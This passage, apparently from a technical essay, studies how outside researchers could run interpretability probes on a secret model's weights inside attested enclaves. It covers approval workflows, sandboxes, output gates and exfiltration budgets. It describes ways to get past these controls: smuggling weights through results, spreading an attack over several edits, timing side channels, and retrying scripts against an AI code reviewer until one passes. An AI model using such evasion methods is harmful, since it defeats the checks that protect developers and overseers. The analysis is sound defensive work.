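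| Steering in a new direction | Numbers in the request | No |
| Recording something for which the tool has no hook | The source code of vllm-lens | Yes, if the image contains the tool |

Almost all of the researcher's twenty edits fall in the first three rows, so the measurement would stay the same all day. Only the code in the image touches the weights, and the developer can read that code in advance. The mounted disk and the notebook, by contrast, let an arbitrary script reach the weights.

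The drawback is that the activations have to leave the enclave. If a layer passes on 6,000 numbers for each token (a word or part of a word) and each number takes two bytes, a 20-token statement produces 240 kilobytes for that layer, and a thousand such statements produce 240 megabytes. Even at one byte per parameter, GLM-5.1's weights would take up 744 gigabytes, about 3,100 times as much, so a limit on output could still prevent copying of the whole model. But the limit would have to be far looser than for a benchmark that returns a single score, and the developer may consider the activations themselves sensitive.

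Pour Demain's design includes controls on what leaves the enclave. McCann-Sayles and Verma report that Pour Demain demonstrated them, but not what limits it set or whether anyone tried to get around the controls. If the developer doesn't want to release any activations, the probe has to be trained inside the enclave. The researcher's script then moves back inside too, and every edit again raises the question of who approves it.

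The restriction in the last row of the table is also bigger than it looks. The announcement of the tool, *vLLM-Lens*, describes it as much faster than the alternatives on a single GPU but less flexible out of the box than nnsight and TransformerLens, two other libraries for studying a model's internals. Cooney's documentation says that anyone who needs another kind of hook has to edit the source, and that a coding agent should find this easy. That edit may be enough on an ordinary server. In an enclave, writing the hook takes a few minutes, but the developer then has to check that it copies out only what it should, and somebody has to build and attest a new image.

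A more flexible interface was in development when the announcement appeared. If it lets researchers send their own hooks to a running model, they could avoid building new images, but their new code would run where it can read the weights. A fixed set of operations protects the developer because researchers can't add to it, so a more convenient tool could easily be less suitable for a secret model.

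### What remains untested

The trials tested different parts of the problem. Google put real weights into an enclave, but the evaluators saw only text. Pour Demain could read activations, but McCann-Sayles and Verma don't mention a developer with weights to protect or an outside evaluator with secret prompts. None of the trials let an outsider examine the internals of a model that its developer wanted to keep secret, which the probe experiment would require.

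Many evaluators want that kind of access. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, argue that evaluators need to understand a model's internals to find risks that don't show in its answers. Tlaie also worked on Pour Demain's test. Fine-tuning, in which an evaluator trains the model a little further to see whether a dangerous ability returns, would require even more access because it changes the weights. None of the trials included fine-tuning.

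No trial followed a researcher through a series of edits either. The 2024 pilot timed one computation. The Gemini evaluations used the procedure with two evaluators and two sets of prompts, but Trask and colleagues don't describe anyone seeing a result, changing the code and asking for approval again. A second approval might take a minute if the reviewers only had to check one changed line, or almost as long as the first if they had to hold another call. The 2024 participants could have tested this by changing a number in the code and going through approval again on the same call.

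New libraries raise a similar question. In 2024, the researcher could import any library while drafting the code, but Trask and colleagues don't report how anyone would have vetted an unfamiliar one or loaded it into a running enclave. In the probe experiment, the researcher needs a new library in the middle of an afternoon's work.

The accounts of the trials also describe no attempts to cheat. Nobody seems to have played a dishonest researcher who hides pieces of the model in a results file, or a dishonest developer who tries to recover the prompts. Such tricks are probably easiest to catch in a single, attentive review of a short program. They would be harder to catch in the eighteenth small edit of the day, particularly if the previous seventeen had all been harmless.

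Model size is a further limitation. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite fitted on one GPU and GLM-5.1 on eight, but Trask and colleagues expect the largest models to need clusters of many machines. Each machine would have to attest to its own software, and Trask and colleagues warned in their 2024 report that the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal information about the model. To try a new hook on a model running on a cluster, a researcher would first have to install the same new image on every machine.

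## What does each change of code cost?

Nobody seems to have timed a full day of edits on a confidential GPU, but each edit sets off the same steps, so a rough estimate is possible. Suppose the measured image contains the researcher's script and the developer insists on approving every version. After changing layer 20 to layer 24, the researcher has to wait for eight steps:

| Step | What happens | Whose time it takes |
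|---|---|---|
| Build | The builder packages the script, Python and the libraries into a new image | Machine |
| Measure | The builder calculates the new value of *m* | Machine |
| Publish | The researcher sends *m* and the changed source to the developer | Machine, mostly |
| Review | The developer reads the change and decides whether to add *m* to *R* | People |
| Restart | The confidential virtual machine starts again from the new image | Machine |
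| Attest | The verifier checks new evidence and the key service releases the key | Machine |
| Reload | The enclave decrypts the weights and moves them to the GPU | Machine |
| Run | The script collects the activations and trains the probe | Machine |

For *n* edits, the day's cost is

*T* = *n* × (build + measure + publish + review + restart + attest + reload + run)

The run would be necessary on an ordinary server too, so attestation adds only the other seven steps. Nearly all the human work is in the review. Wilde and colleagues note that auditing source code and compiling it to get a trusted measurement takes time and requires more expertise than most users have. A developer's engineers have the expertise, but they also have other work.

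### Twenty edits at the pilot's pace

In the 2024 pilot, Trask and colleagues took 28 minutes to agree on one computation and run it, and the human part took about 27 of those minutes. At that pace, the human part of twenty edits would take 20 × 27 = 540 minutes, or nine hours. The build service that Hugenroth and colleagues tested took 42 seconds to start, which would add 20 × 42 = 840 seconds, or 14 minutes. The total of nine hours and 14 minutes is longer than a normal working day.

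The total staff time is also more than nine hours, because everyone in the pilot was on the same call. If each organisation sent one person, twenty such calls would take eighteen hours of staff time.

The length of a first joint session is a poor guide to how long a small later edit will take, though. In those 27 minutes, the participants also had to assemble the evaluation, agree on rules for its inputs and outputs, and get used to the system. A reviewer who approved the script half an hour ago only has to check that a 20 has become a 24. But in ordinary work the reviewer may be in a meeting when the request arrives, which would delay the approval.

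The total therefore depends heavily on the assumptions. In the table below, the times in the top row come from the pilot, and the rest are guesses. For a large model, the table adds six minutes per reload, about the time needed to transfer 744 gigabytes of weights at 2 gigabytes a second.

| Assumption | People, per submission | Machine, per submission | Submissions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
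| Every edit takes as long as the pilot's session | 27 min | 1 min | 20 | 9 h 20 min |
| A reviewer stands by and reads only the changed line | 2 min | 1 min | 20 | 1 h |
| The same, with a large model to reload | 2 min | 7 min | 20 | 3 h |
| The reviewer answers an hour after each request | 60 min | 1 min | 20 | 20 h 20 min |
| The researcher submits five edits at a time, with a large model | 10 min | 7 min | 4 | 1 h 8 min |

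An hour's delay is normal between two organisations, and it would limit the researcher to seven edits in an eight-hour day. The reviewer might spend only two minutes of that hour reading. To avoid the delay, the developer would have to keep a reviewer available all day, who could probably do little other work that needs concentration.

Submitting edits in groups helps only when no edit depends on the result of another. In the probe experiment, the researcher tries layer 24 because layer 20 failed, so they can't submit both changes together. They could instead submit a script that tries every layer, which a reviewer could approve just once. This is sensible, but it works only for choices the researcher has thought of in advance.

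Engineers can remove much of the machine time. A measured loader avoids the restart and reload, which would cut the three hours in the third row to about 40 minutes, nearly all of it review. Trask and colleagues similarly expected more engineering to fix their pilot's delay in moving and running the material, and they called for research into how organisations could avoid the half-hour process of reaching agreement.

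### Lists, signatures and logs

The developer can change the rule the verifier uses to accept new versions. With a list of hashes, the verifier accepts a version if its hash *m* is in the list *R*. This is the strictest rule and requires trust only in whoever maintains the list, but every edit to the code needs a new entry.

The verifier can instead check who approved the version. A reviewer signs the hash of the new script with a private key, and the verifier accepts any script with a valid signature from that key. *A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system* (Ozga, Le Quoc and Fetzer, 2021) describes a 2015 proposal to do this for Linux files, which would let a verifier hold one certificate instead of a list of every permitted hash. Signing mostly shortens the publishing step, which was already short, because the developer no longer has to update the verifier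 after each edit. The reviewer still has to read each edit before signing it.

Giving the researcher the key would save more time, since they could sign each edit in a second. But then the developer would have to trust the researcher with everything the script can access, including the weights.

Signatures also carry risks that a list doesn't. Anyone who steals the key can approve anything, and Ozga and colleagues cite leaks of major Linux distributions' signing keys that affected millions of users. A signature stays valid even if the signer changes their mind. In a replay attack, an attacker supplies an old signed version with a known flaw, and in a freeze attack, they hide the existence of a newer one. Suppose a reviewer signs the noon version of the script and notices at two o'clock that it writes too much to the results file. The noon version will still pass the next day unless the signature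 has expired by then or the verifier keeps a list of withdrawn versions.

Ozga and colleagues reduce these risks by keeping the signing key in an enclave. Their system rewrites unsafe installation scripts in Alpine Linux packages, signs the files and passes the packages on. It supported 99.76% of the packages in Alpine's main and community collections. It queries several copies of the package repository to find the current version and requires enough of them to agree, which took up to 2.2 seconds. No person has to approve each package, because the software applies fixed rules about what an installation script may change. An automatic signer for research code would need an equally clear rule about what a script may do with the weights.

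A transparency log allows code to run before anyone has reviewed it. The measured loader would hash the edited script, send the hash to the log, wait for a receipt and then start the script. A reviewer would read the new entries that evening. *Attestable Audit* describes an existing proposal for such a service, which records signed claims about source code, builds and reviews, and returns a receipt for each claim.

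Writing to a log takes very little time. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an AI agent inside an enclave must record what it will disclose, to whom and why before it sends anything out. On a benchmark with frequent calls to outside services, keeping these records added 0.44% to the time per task. The system logs disclosures rather than scripts, but logging twenty script edits a day should also add very little time.

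Shiina and colleagues also explain that a log's operator could cheat by showing different histories to different readers, which is called a split view, or by presenting an old copy of the log as the current one. Readers can detect a split view by comparing what they see, and independent witnesses can help. The log can also run in its own enclave, but an operator could start two logs with the same honest software, and both would pass attestation. Shiina and colleagues therefore give each log a unique key, which the enclave reports when it attests. Readers use this key to check that the entries they receive come from the same log.

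The developer's bigger problem is that the review comes too late. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) argues that transparency doesn't ensure security but lets more people examine a system, which can help find problems faster. If a script sends out the weights, finding it that evening doesn't get them back. The log then works mainly as a deterrent. Shiina and colleagues openly assume that their provider refrains from misconduct that users could detect. An established institute that wants to keep its access would probably refrain too, but a log can't deter an attacker who has hidden malicious code in one of the institute's libraries.

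### How dstack ties approval to keys

The approval rule can also be part of the service that holds the decryption keys. dstack, an open-source framework for confidential containers, does this with smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain. Zhou, Wang and Yin (2025), in *Dstack*, designed it for blockchain applications, where users don't want to depend on a developer's promise not to change the code. If the encrypted data were a model's weights, an edit to the probe script would go through their upgrade process like this:

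1. The researcher publishes the new version and submits its hash to the project's contract.
2. The contract asks for signatures from named people, who could include the developer's engineers and an outside auditor.
3. The blockchain records each signature.
4. When enough people have signed, the contract adds the hash to its list of permitted versions.
5. A second contract, which covers the whole system, updates its own records.
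6. The key service reads those records and starts giving keys to enclaves that run the new version.
7. The researcher starts the new version, which can now decrypt the weights.

The enclave has to prove which version of the code it is running before it gets a key. According to zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack*, dstack hashes the file that describes an application's containers and adds the hash to Intel TDX's fourth run-time register before the key service sends the enclave any keys.

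Control of the contract can be lax or strict, depending on whether one person or several own it. *Understanding onchain kms*, in the documentation from Phala, the company behind dstack, says that whoever deploys the contract owns it at first and can add permitted hashes alone. Phala's *multisig governance* describes how a single owner can calculate the hash, record it and start the update with one command. When several people share ownership, they have to prepare, approve and commit each update in separate steps.

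Shared ownership makes it hard for one person to slip in a bad version. Lit Protocol runs its own enclaves this way, and its *upgrade governance* states that no employee or other single party can change the production code alone. Several people have to approve the new hash, and someone has to deploy the new version as a separate step.

Phala also recommends a timelock, an enforced wait between approval and use. Its *On-chain Governance Model* requires several signatures and a timelock for every change of authorisation, and records each change publicly. For a service that changes once a month, a one-day wait is a minor delay that gives people time to spot a mistake. The researcher's twenty edits would take twenty days with the same timelock, because each edit depends on the result of the one before.

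Phala's upgrade instructions require this process whenever an upgrade changes the measurements, for example by using a different container image. The contract therefore cannot control code that is not measured, such as lines typed into a notebook.

| Rule | What the verifier checks | What the developer also has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| List of hashes | The measurement is on the list | Whoever maintains the list |
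| Signer's identity | An approved key signed the code | The signer's judgement, the safety of the key and a way to withdraw old versions |
| Transparency log | The log contains the code's hash | The log's completeness, and reviewers who read it in time |
| Key release under a policy | The policy permits this version | The people who can sign, the contracts, the blockchain and the key service |

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that people still have to audit the code, because the contract can't establish that it is correct. For research inside one developer's building, the blockchain seems unnecessary, since an ordinary key service could require two signatures and keep a log. The blockchain might be more useful when the developer and the researcher distrust each other and neither wants the other to control the list. Neither option reduces the time a reviewer needs to read each edit.

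### What access do researchers need?

The figure of twenty edits a day is an illustration. The main evidence on how safety researchers work covers their access to models rather than how they edit code. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, reviewed 66 safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers. The papers appeared between 2020 and April 2023, so the results describe an earlier stage of the field.

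Of the 25 papers on interpretability, 14 used models that the authors' own organisations had built, nine used open models, and two combined several kinds of access. None relied only on an API, the remote interface that customers use, whereas five of the 15 papers that evaluated models did. This fits the fact that a probe needs access to a model's internals, while a benchmark needs only its text output.

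Most interpretability researchers were therefore used to models on which they could run new code immediately. Seven interviewees, all at universities, said that access largely determines which projects they pursue. One recalled that their laboratory had "settled on other projects to avoid the limitations". Some researchers might react the same way if they had to wait an hour for approval after each edit, and choose an open model even if the secret model would have been more informative.

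Bucknall and Trager list the kinds of access that researchers use. Two of them, inspecting and modifying a model's internals, let researchers insert their own functions. They give probes as an example, and note that a researcher might train one without seeing the exact activations. The probe script could therefore stay inside the enclave and return only a score, which would reveal much less about the model than 240 megabytes of activations. But the inserted function is new code, so the developer has to decide whether to allow it.

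In *Position*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) raise a different objection to per-version approval. They argue that evaluators need protection from developers as well as access to activations, gradients and output probabilities. They criticise an earlier proposal in which the model's owner would see and approve all audit code, because an owner who knows how a test works can prepare for it. Their example is Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that recognised the official emissions test from signs such as speed and steering-wheel position. The emission controls worked properly during the test and less well on the road.

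A developer who reviews twenty versions of the probe script learns more than one who reviews only the final version. The edits show which layers the researcher tried, what went wrong and which score looked suspicious. The developer might use that knowledge to train its next model so that this particular probe no longer detects the signal, even though the model behaves as before.

Bucknall and colleagues also present the opposite view, that evaluators benefit when developers know what the evaluators are doing. After an outside audit, Anthropic's staff wrote that they could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if they had known the auditors' approach earlier. This is a fair point about an honest developer, but Bucknall and colleagues reply that the developer could provide much of the same help without seeing the test, by giving evaluators more access or information.

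### When AI agents write the edits

The estimates so far assume that a person types the edits. A researcher could also have an AI agent write much of the code, as Cooney's vLLM-lens documentation suggests for new hooks.

With an agent that writes and runs variations of the probe, the researcher might easily make 100 edits a day instead of 20. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take a person 3 hours 20 minutes. Reviewing 900 edits a day would take 30 hours. The edits would probably also be longer, because an agent can rewrite a whole file as easily as change one number.

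An AI reviewer could keep up with this volume, since a model can read a few hundred lines in seconds and the developer can run many copies. It could also reread the whole script after each edit, which a person is unlikely to do. This matters because a dishonest researcher could spread an attack over several edits. For example, the first edit could add a function that saves an array to the results file, the second could let a setting choose the array, and the third could change that setting from the activations to a block of weights. A reviewer who looks only at the changed lines might approve all three.

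AI review could also keep the test private. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025) proposes that, during attestation, a public model check the private parts of a program for concerns the user has specified. *Attestable Audit* lists AI code review among the automatic checks that could run inside a TEE. The hardware signs a statement containing the hash of the source, the reviewer's settings and prompts, and the verdict. The developer would learn that the script had passed without reading it, which answers much of Bucknall and colleagues' objection.

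It is much less clear how far the developer could rely on the verdict. The 2025 proposal offers only a "soft guarantee". The prototype for *Attestable Audit* had no AI reviewer and ran only a syntax check and Bandit, a tool that scans Python code for common security problems. Bandit looks for careless programming, so a neatly written script that copies the weights might well pass.

*Attestable Audit* also warns that the owner of the code can run many audits and show only the favourable results. Suppose an AI reviewer catches a certain malicious script 95% of the time, and each attempt is independent. After 20 attempts, the chance that the script has passed at least once is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The developer could prevent repeated attempts by logging every submission and ending the session after a rejection. But if the reviewer also wrongly rejected 2% of harmless edits, 900 edits a day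 would produce 18 false alarms, and people would have to examine each one before work could continue.

The reviewer's instructions are public in this design, so an attacker could also test scripts on a private copy of the AI reviewer until one passed every time. Human reviewers have known weaknesses too, but the developer's engineers would notice if an attacker tried a script on them that many times. AI review therefore looks useful for sorting edits so that people read only the unusual ones. Relying on it alone to protect a valuable model would be risky until somebody has measured how well it withstands deliberate attacks.

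### Drafting on dummy data and other models

A researcher can also reduce the number of edits that need approval by developing the script elsewhere and submitting only settled versions. OpenSAFELY, the English health-records platform, works this way with records that cover more than 99% of England's population. Researchers never see an individual patient's record (Nab, Schaffer and colleagues, 2024, *OpenSAFELY*). They write and test their code on dummy data, which the platform generates with the same structure as the real dataset. They then send the code to run on the real records, and see only tables, graphs and other combined results.

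OpenSAFELY provides fixed software images, so the code runs with the same library versions on the researcher's computer and on the real data. The researcher can also set the whole analysis to run automatically on dummy data after every edit, which catches many errors early. This would help with a confidential GPU, where a typing error could otherwise use up a round of approval. Nab and colleagues cite a study of shared research code in R, in which 74% of files failed when rerun, and 56% still failed after some repairs.

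OpenSAFELY lets researchers edit their code as often as they like, without requiring a reviewer to approve each version. It keeps a public log of every line of code that has run on the real records, and people check the results by hand before release. A researcher with a secret test would have to adapt the log, though, because OpenSAFELY's users agree to publish their code within 12 months of its first run on real data.

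Stand-ins can be more or less realistic. *Four checks for low-fidelity synthetic data* (2025) distinguishes data for writing code that will later run on the real data from data for planning an analysis. For planning, the relationships in the synthetic data have to be roughly right. Substitutes for a secret model differ in much the same way. A mock model returns made-up numbers in the right format, while an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, has really learned something about true and false statements. For the edits in the probe experiment, they would probably help as follows:

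| Edit | Mock model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a mismatched array | Enough | Enough |
| Add a library for a new classifier | Shows whether it runs | Also shows whether it can find a signal |
| Read the activations at a different word | No help | Probably a good guide |
| Add a control for statement length | Tests the code | Likely to reveal the problem, which lies in the statements |
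| Change layer 20 to layer 24 | No help | A rough guess at best |

If the researcher could make fourteen of the twenty edits on an open model, six would still need the secret model. At the pilot's 28 minutes each, those six would take 2 hours 48 minutes, compared with more than nine hours for all twenty. If a reviewer were standing by and each edit took three minutes, the six would take 18 minutes, which seems bearable.

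Results from a settled version of the code are also better evidence. *To democratize research with sensitive data* (2024) argues that analysts have less room for questionable research practices when they develop a script openly on synthetic data and run it only once on the real data. A researcher who tries twenty versions of a probe on the same statements may get a good score by luck. One approved run on new statements would be more convincing, and the signed measurement would show which version produced the result.

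This works best when the researcher already has a hypothesis. Ito, Hsu and Ogata (2026), in *Training-Free Private Synthesis with Validation*, argue that random dummy data suits much of medicine, where researchers often know what they expect to find. They say researchers in education usually have to explore the data before forming a hypothesis, and random data can't help with that. Checking the output of every exploratory analysis run on the real data would be impractical.

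Ito and colleagues tried more realistic stand-ins. They gave language models summary statistics about pupils, with noise added for privacy, and had the models write programs to generate synthetic data. Four researchers explored this data and then submitted code to check their findings on the real records. On average, only 36% of the findings held up. The study was small and used pupils' records, which are very different from a model's activations, so the percentage doesn't apply here. But the stand-ins came from statistics on the data they replaced, whereas an open-weight model is trained separately from the model it stands in for.

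Open models may also lack the ability that the researcher wants to study. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees gave the example of telling a model that *x* and *y* stand for certain words and then using them in the rest of the conversation. The largest closed models did this easily in 2023, but the open ones struggled, and the interviewee wondered whether it was worth studying the inner workings of a model that couldn't do the task. Open models have improved a lot since then, so this problem is less common.

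Researchers still can't answer a question about one particular secret model by testing on a better open model. The probe's results on the secret model may depend on training that the developer has never disclosed. The two models may also have different numbers of layers, so "layer 24" may not refer to a comparable place in both. If the probe works on the open model and fails on the secret one, the cause could be the wrong layer, the wrong word or the absence of any signal. The researcher has to look at the secret model's activations to find out which, and then choose the next edit based on them.

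## Can a fixed, attested platform run code nobody has approved?

A developer wants to approve every edit because the script runs with full access to the weights. If the software beneath could keep the script from doing harm, the developer would only have to approve that software. A two-layer design tries to do this. The lower layer is a platform that holds the weights, confines the researcher's code and controls what leaves the enclave. The developer reviews the platform once, and attestation shows that the machine loaded it. The upper layer is the researcher's code, which can change freely.

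With what Tlaie and Farrell call "de facto white-box" access, an evaluator can indirectly run any process on the model but cannot copy its parameters.

For the probe experiment, the platform would need four parts:

| Part | Job |
|---|---|
| Model server | Keeps the weights on the GPU and answers requests for activations |
| Sandbox | Gives the script Python and memory, but no network connection or lasting storage |
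| Monitor | Enforces the sandbox's limits and wipes it after each run |
| Output gate | Checks each result and encrypts it for the researcher |

The software image contains all four parts, so *m* covers them, but it doesn't contain the researcher's script.

### From layer 20 to layer 24

In the morning, the machine starts, the key service finds *m* in *R* and releases the key, and the model server loads the weights. After the probe fails at layer 20, the next edit goes like this:

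1. The researcher changes the number and sends the script and the private statements over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.
2. The monitor starts an empty sandbox and copies both into it.
3. The script asks the model server for the activations at layer 24. The server runs the model and copies the numbers into the sandbox.
4. The script trains the probe and writes out a score.
5. The gate checks that the score has a permitted form and encrypts it for the researcher.
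6. The monitor wipes the sandbox.

None of these steps changes the software image or the kernel's command line, so a report signed at five o'clock contains the same *m* as one signed at nine, although the script has changed twenty times. Each edit needed eight steps when the developer approved every version, but now it needs only the run itself and a short wait for the new sandbox.

The afternoon's new library needs no approval either. The researcher sends it along with the script, and a malicious library can do no more than the script can. It can't send the statements to the library's author, because the gate encrypts everything for the researcher. It could still falsify the probe's score, so the researcher has reason to pin libraries even if the developer no longer cares.

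The measurement also stayed the same when the researcher used a mounted disk or a notebook, but in those layouts the script could read the weights and send them anywhere. The two-layer design is safer only if the script can't escape the sandbox and the gate is strict.

### What keeps the script inside?

A TEE doesn't confine the code it contains, so the platform has to add a boundary of its own.

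The simplest boundary is between two processes. The operating system's kernel gives each process separate memory and can refuse its system calls, the requests a program makes to open files or connections. The sandboxed builder that Hugenroth and colleagues tested works this way. *Confining Untrusted Programs within Confidential VMs* (2024) describes Cabin, a prototype that redirects and filters system calls inside an SEV-SNP virtual machine. Each redirected call took several times as long as usual, but two benchmarks slowed by only about 5% and 10%. If the kernel enforces the boundary, the developer has to trust all of Linux, because a single flaw in it could let a dishonest researcher cross the boundary.

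*EnclaveDom* (Melara, Freedman and Bowman, 2019) separates parts of a single process by using hardware tags to divide an enclave's memory into up to 16 areas. A policy determines which functions may use each area. But a program can change its own access to the areas with an ordinary processor instruction, and EnclaveDom doesn't try to stop attacks that redirect a program's execution, so it would probably protect the weights better from a carelessly written library than from a script written to steal them.

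**NestedSGX**, presented in *The Road to Trust* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024), uses SEV-SNP's privilege levels to run a security monitor and small enclaves at the highest level, with Linux and ordinary programs below them. Linux can't read the monitor's or the enclaves' memory. AMD's signed report covers the monitor, which measures each enclave and signs a second report on it. Linux can load any code, but that code never appears in an enclave's measurement.

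This is close to the two-layer design. The model server could run in an enclave and the researcher's Python in the Linux below, so changing layer 20 to layer 24 in the Python would alter neither report. Each call into an enclave took about 12 microseconds, so a thousand requests for activations would add about 12 milliseconds. Real programs that mostly compute slowed by less than 2%, and those that do a lot of input and output slowed by up to 16%. In a separate disk benchmark, reading was about 35% slower.

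NestedSGX protects the weights from the script, but it doesn't control what the script does with the activations it receives. Linux has a network connection, so the script could send them all out. Moving the script into an enclave wouldn't help. *Erebor* (Zhang, Priolkar and colleagues, 2025) explains that NestedSGX trusts the software inside an enclave and lets it communicate through system calls, which a malicious program can use to leak data.

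### Sandboxes for untrusted code on secret data

**Ryoan**, a 2016 system, was built to run code that its users don't trust. According to Zhang and colleagues, it lets several service providers process a client's data without leaking it. Ryoan runs their programs in SGX enclaves and uses software fault isolation, in which the compiler restricts what a program's instructions can reach. These restrictions can slow a program considerably.

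**Erebor** does a similar job for a whole confidential virtual machine with Intel TDX. At start-up, the machine first loads only its firmware and a monitor, and the hardware measures both. The monitor then scans the Linux kernel for instructions that could override the monitor's control, and refuses to start the kernel if it finds any. A remote party therefore has to recognise only the firmware and the monitor, which has fewer than 5,000 lines of code. Zhang and colleagues compare the monitor with a kernel from another TDX system, which has 57,000 lines.

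Each Erebor sandbox prepares its files, threads and memory before any secret data arrives. After that, the monitor kills the program if it makes a system call. A built-in library imitates the usual services, such as opening a file, inside the sandbox's own memory. Results can leave only through the monitor, which encrypts and pads them to a fixed length so their size reveals nothing. Adapting an ordinary program takes tens of lines of code.

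One test ran a small language model, Llama 2 7B, on the processor. The model ran about 13% slower than in an ordinary confidential virtual machine, the largest slowdown of the five programs tested. Several sandboxes can read one shared copy of a model, which cut the memory eight of them needed from about 36 GB to 8 GB. Each edit could therefore get a fresh sandbox without reloading the model.

Erebor's guarantee fits the researcher better than the developer, because it is designed for a client who owns the secret data and receives the results. If the researcher is the client and the developer supplies the model's code, that code can't leak the private statements. But the developer wants to keep the weights from the researcher, who receives the results. Even a perfect sandbox would deliver the weights to the researcher if the script wrote them into its results, so the developer depends on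 the rules at the output gate.

Erebor also doesn't stop a program from sending signals through timing. A script could finish early to signal a 1 and late to signal a 0, or slow down shared hardware in a pattern that another program can detect. At one kilobyte a second, it would send 86 MB a day past the gate. *IOValve* (Lee, Drean and colleagues, 2025) argues that such channels void the guarantees of existing sandboxes.

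That seems too sweeping for this case, since someone outside has to receive the signal. On a machine the developer owns and doesn't share, the most likely receiver is the researcher, who sees when results arrive. Zhang and colleagues suggest releasing outputs at fixed intervals. If the gate released results only once a minute and stopped every run after an hour, the arrival time would carry at most about six bits. On a shared cloud machine, the researcher could work with another customer or a cloud employee, and the problem would be much harder.

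### Can any of them confine work on a GPU?

Erebor excludes GPUs and other accelerators, and Wang and colleagues tested NestedSGX only on CPUs. The GPU's driver is usually part of the Linux kernel. A hostile kernel could probably use the driver to read the weights from the GPU, even if it couldn't read the enclave's memory.

Lee and colleagues do cover GPU work, by drawing the boundary around the entire machine. They give it only one network connection, through a card with its own processor, memory and operating system. The user attests the card, and the card then starts the machine. Nothing on the machine has to be trusted, not even PyTorch, NVIDIA's software or Linux. The card blocks any connection the user hasn't authorised. Between machines, it sends encrypted packets of a fixed size at fixed times, and fills them with dummy data when there is nothing to send.

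In one test, a program on the machine tried to create a timing signal by overloading the memory. With an ordinary connection, the average delay rose from 6.06 to 8.75 microseconds, which an observer could easily notice. With the card's separate memory, it rose from 7.04 to 7.09 microseconds. Fine-tuning Llama 3 on two machines with one GPU each took 2.1% to 4.1% longer, and PyTorch needed no changes.

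IOValve protects against software attacks but not physical ones, and it works on whole machines rather than confidential virtual machines. Someone in the building could defeat it by plugging in a second network card. A developer could accept this risk in its own building, but the researcher would then have to trust the developer's staff with the private statements. Like Erebor, IOValve assumes that the results go to the owner of the secret data.

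Lee and colleagues mention other sandboxes that can use a GPU, including Continuum AI, but say these still share a processor with untrusted software and so remain open to timing signals. None of the systems described here runs unapproved code on a confidential GPU and sends the results to someone other than the owner of the weights.

The probe script may not need a GPU. It uses the activations at one token of each statement instead of all 20, so a thousand statements produce 12 MB instead of 240 MB. An ordinary CPU can quickly train a simple classifier on that much data. The model server, which the developer has reviewed, would be the only program using the GPU, and the script could run in a CPU-only sandbox like Erebor's.

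Other methods would be harder to separate from the GPU. Tlaie and Farrell list techniques that trace a behaviour along particular paths through a model, erase a concept from its activations, or calculate gradients. The model server could offer common versions of these as settings, as the vllm-lens harness does for steering. A new method would need new code inside the model server, which the developer would have to approve.

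### Python in a shared interpreter

Code in a Python process can normally inspect and replace almost anything else there. If the script ran in the same process as the model server, and the output gate kept its limit in a variable there, the script could remove the limit with one line, such as `gate.max_bytes = 10**12`. Sharing a process would otherwise be simpler, because the script could use the model directly without copying activations between processes.

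Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, had to deal with this problem. Their system lets a developer prove which data went into training a model. Some of its checking functions run in the same interpreter as the developer's training code, which might try to alter them. The system protects six kinds of Python state:

| What it protects | How |
|---|---|
| The function's identity | Hashes its compiled instructions and checks them again at each call |
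| The function's surroundings | Copies the variables, default values and modules it uses |
| Source code | Rejects functions that use changeable shared data or commands such as `eval` and `getattr` |
| Compiled instructions | Rejects functions that change shared variables, alter objects or import modules |
| Outside libraries | Seals them too, and requires the checker to load first |
| Run-time compilation | Compiles the function itself and seals the result |

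These restrictions apply to the checking functions, which Liu and Sharma wrote themselves, not to the developer's training code. Even so, they call the protection "best-effort" and say the goal is "not containment of arbitrary user programs". They want to detect changes to their own functions, and imperfect checks may be good enough for that.

Keeping weights secret is harder, because a script can read them without changing anything. It could copy the weights into its results even if all six protections worked. Applying the same restrictions to the researcher's code would probably break PyTorch and many other libraries, which use the forbidden commands heavily. Compiled libraries could also bypass Python's restrictions by reading the process's memory directly.

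The script and the model server therefore need to run in separate processes at least, and preferably with a stronger boundary between them. Requests between them should use a plain data format. Pickle, Python's own format for saving objects, can run code when a program loads the data, so a server that accepted pickled requests would let the script run code inside the server's process.

This makes the fixed platform larger than the design suggests. Erebor's monitor is short enough to review, but the platform also includes a GPU driver and a large, fast-changing model server such as vLLM. The server has to handle requests from a script that may be hostile, so the developer can't ignore its security fixes. The platform will still need re-attestation, though perhaps once a month rather than twenty times a day.

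### How much may leave?

Suppose the sandbox holds and the gate lets out 10 MB a day. GLM-5.1's weights take up 744 GB at one byte per parameter, so copying them would take

744,000 MB ÷ 10 MB per day = 74,400 days, or about 204 years.

Storing each parameter in half a byte, which usually lowers quality somewhat, would reduce this to 102 years. If the limit applied to each researcher separately, 50 groups working together could copy the full version in about four years. The limit should therefore apply to the model as a whole. Even a generous limit then protects the complete weights well.

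The developer has other secrets, though, and many are much smaller. The next table compares the sizes of what a thief might want and what an honest researcher might need. The sizes are rough and assume a layer that outputs 6,000 numbers at two bytes each.

| Output | Who wants it | Size | Time at 10 MB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete weights | Thief | 744 GB | 204 years |
| Sparse autoencoder with 100,000 features | Researcher | 2.4 GB | 240 days |
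| One layer's activations for 1,000 statements of 20 tokens | Researcher | 240 MB | 24 days |
| Compressed difference from a known model | Thief | 123 MB | 12 days |
| Trained probe | Researcher | 12 KB | About 0.1% of one day's limit |
| Summary of the architecture | Thief | 1 KB | About 0.01% of one day's limit |

A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that separates activations into features that people can interpret more easily. Tlaie and Farrell think sparse autoencoders are probably among the most promising interpretability methods. The one in the table would take eight months to export. The researcher could avoid that wait by leaving the autoencoder in encrypted storage on the platform and exporting only findings about its features.

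The architecture summary would include the number of layers, their width and how the model divides work among its parts. A competitor might learn a good deal from a single page of this. The model server could hide some of it from the script, but the script can still determine a layer's width by counting the numbers it receives.

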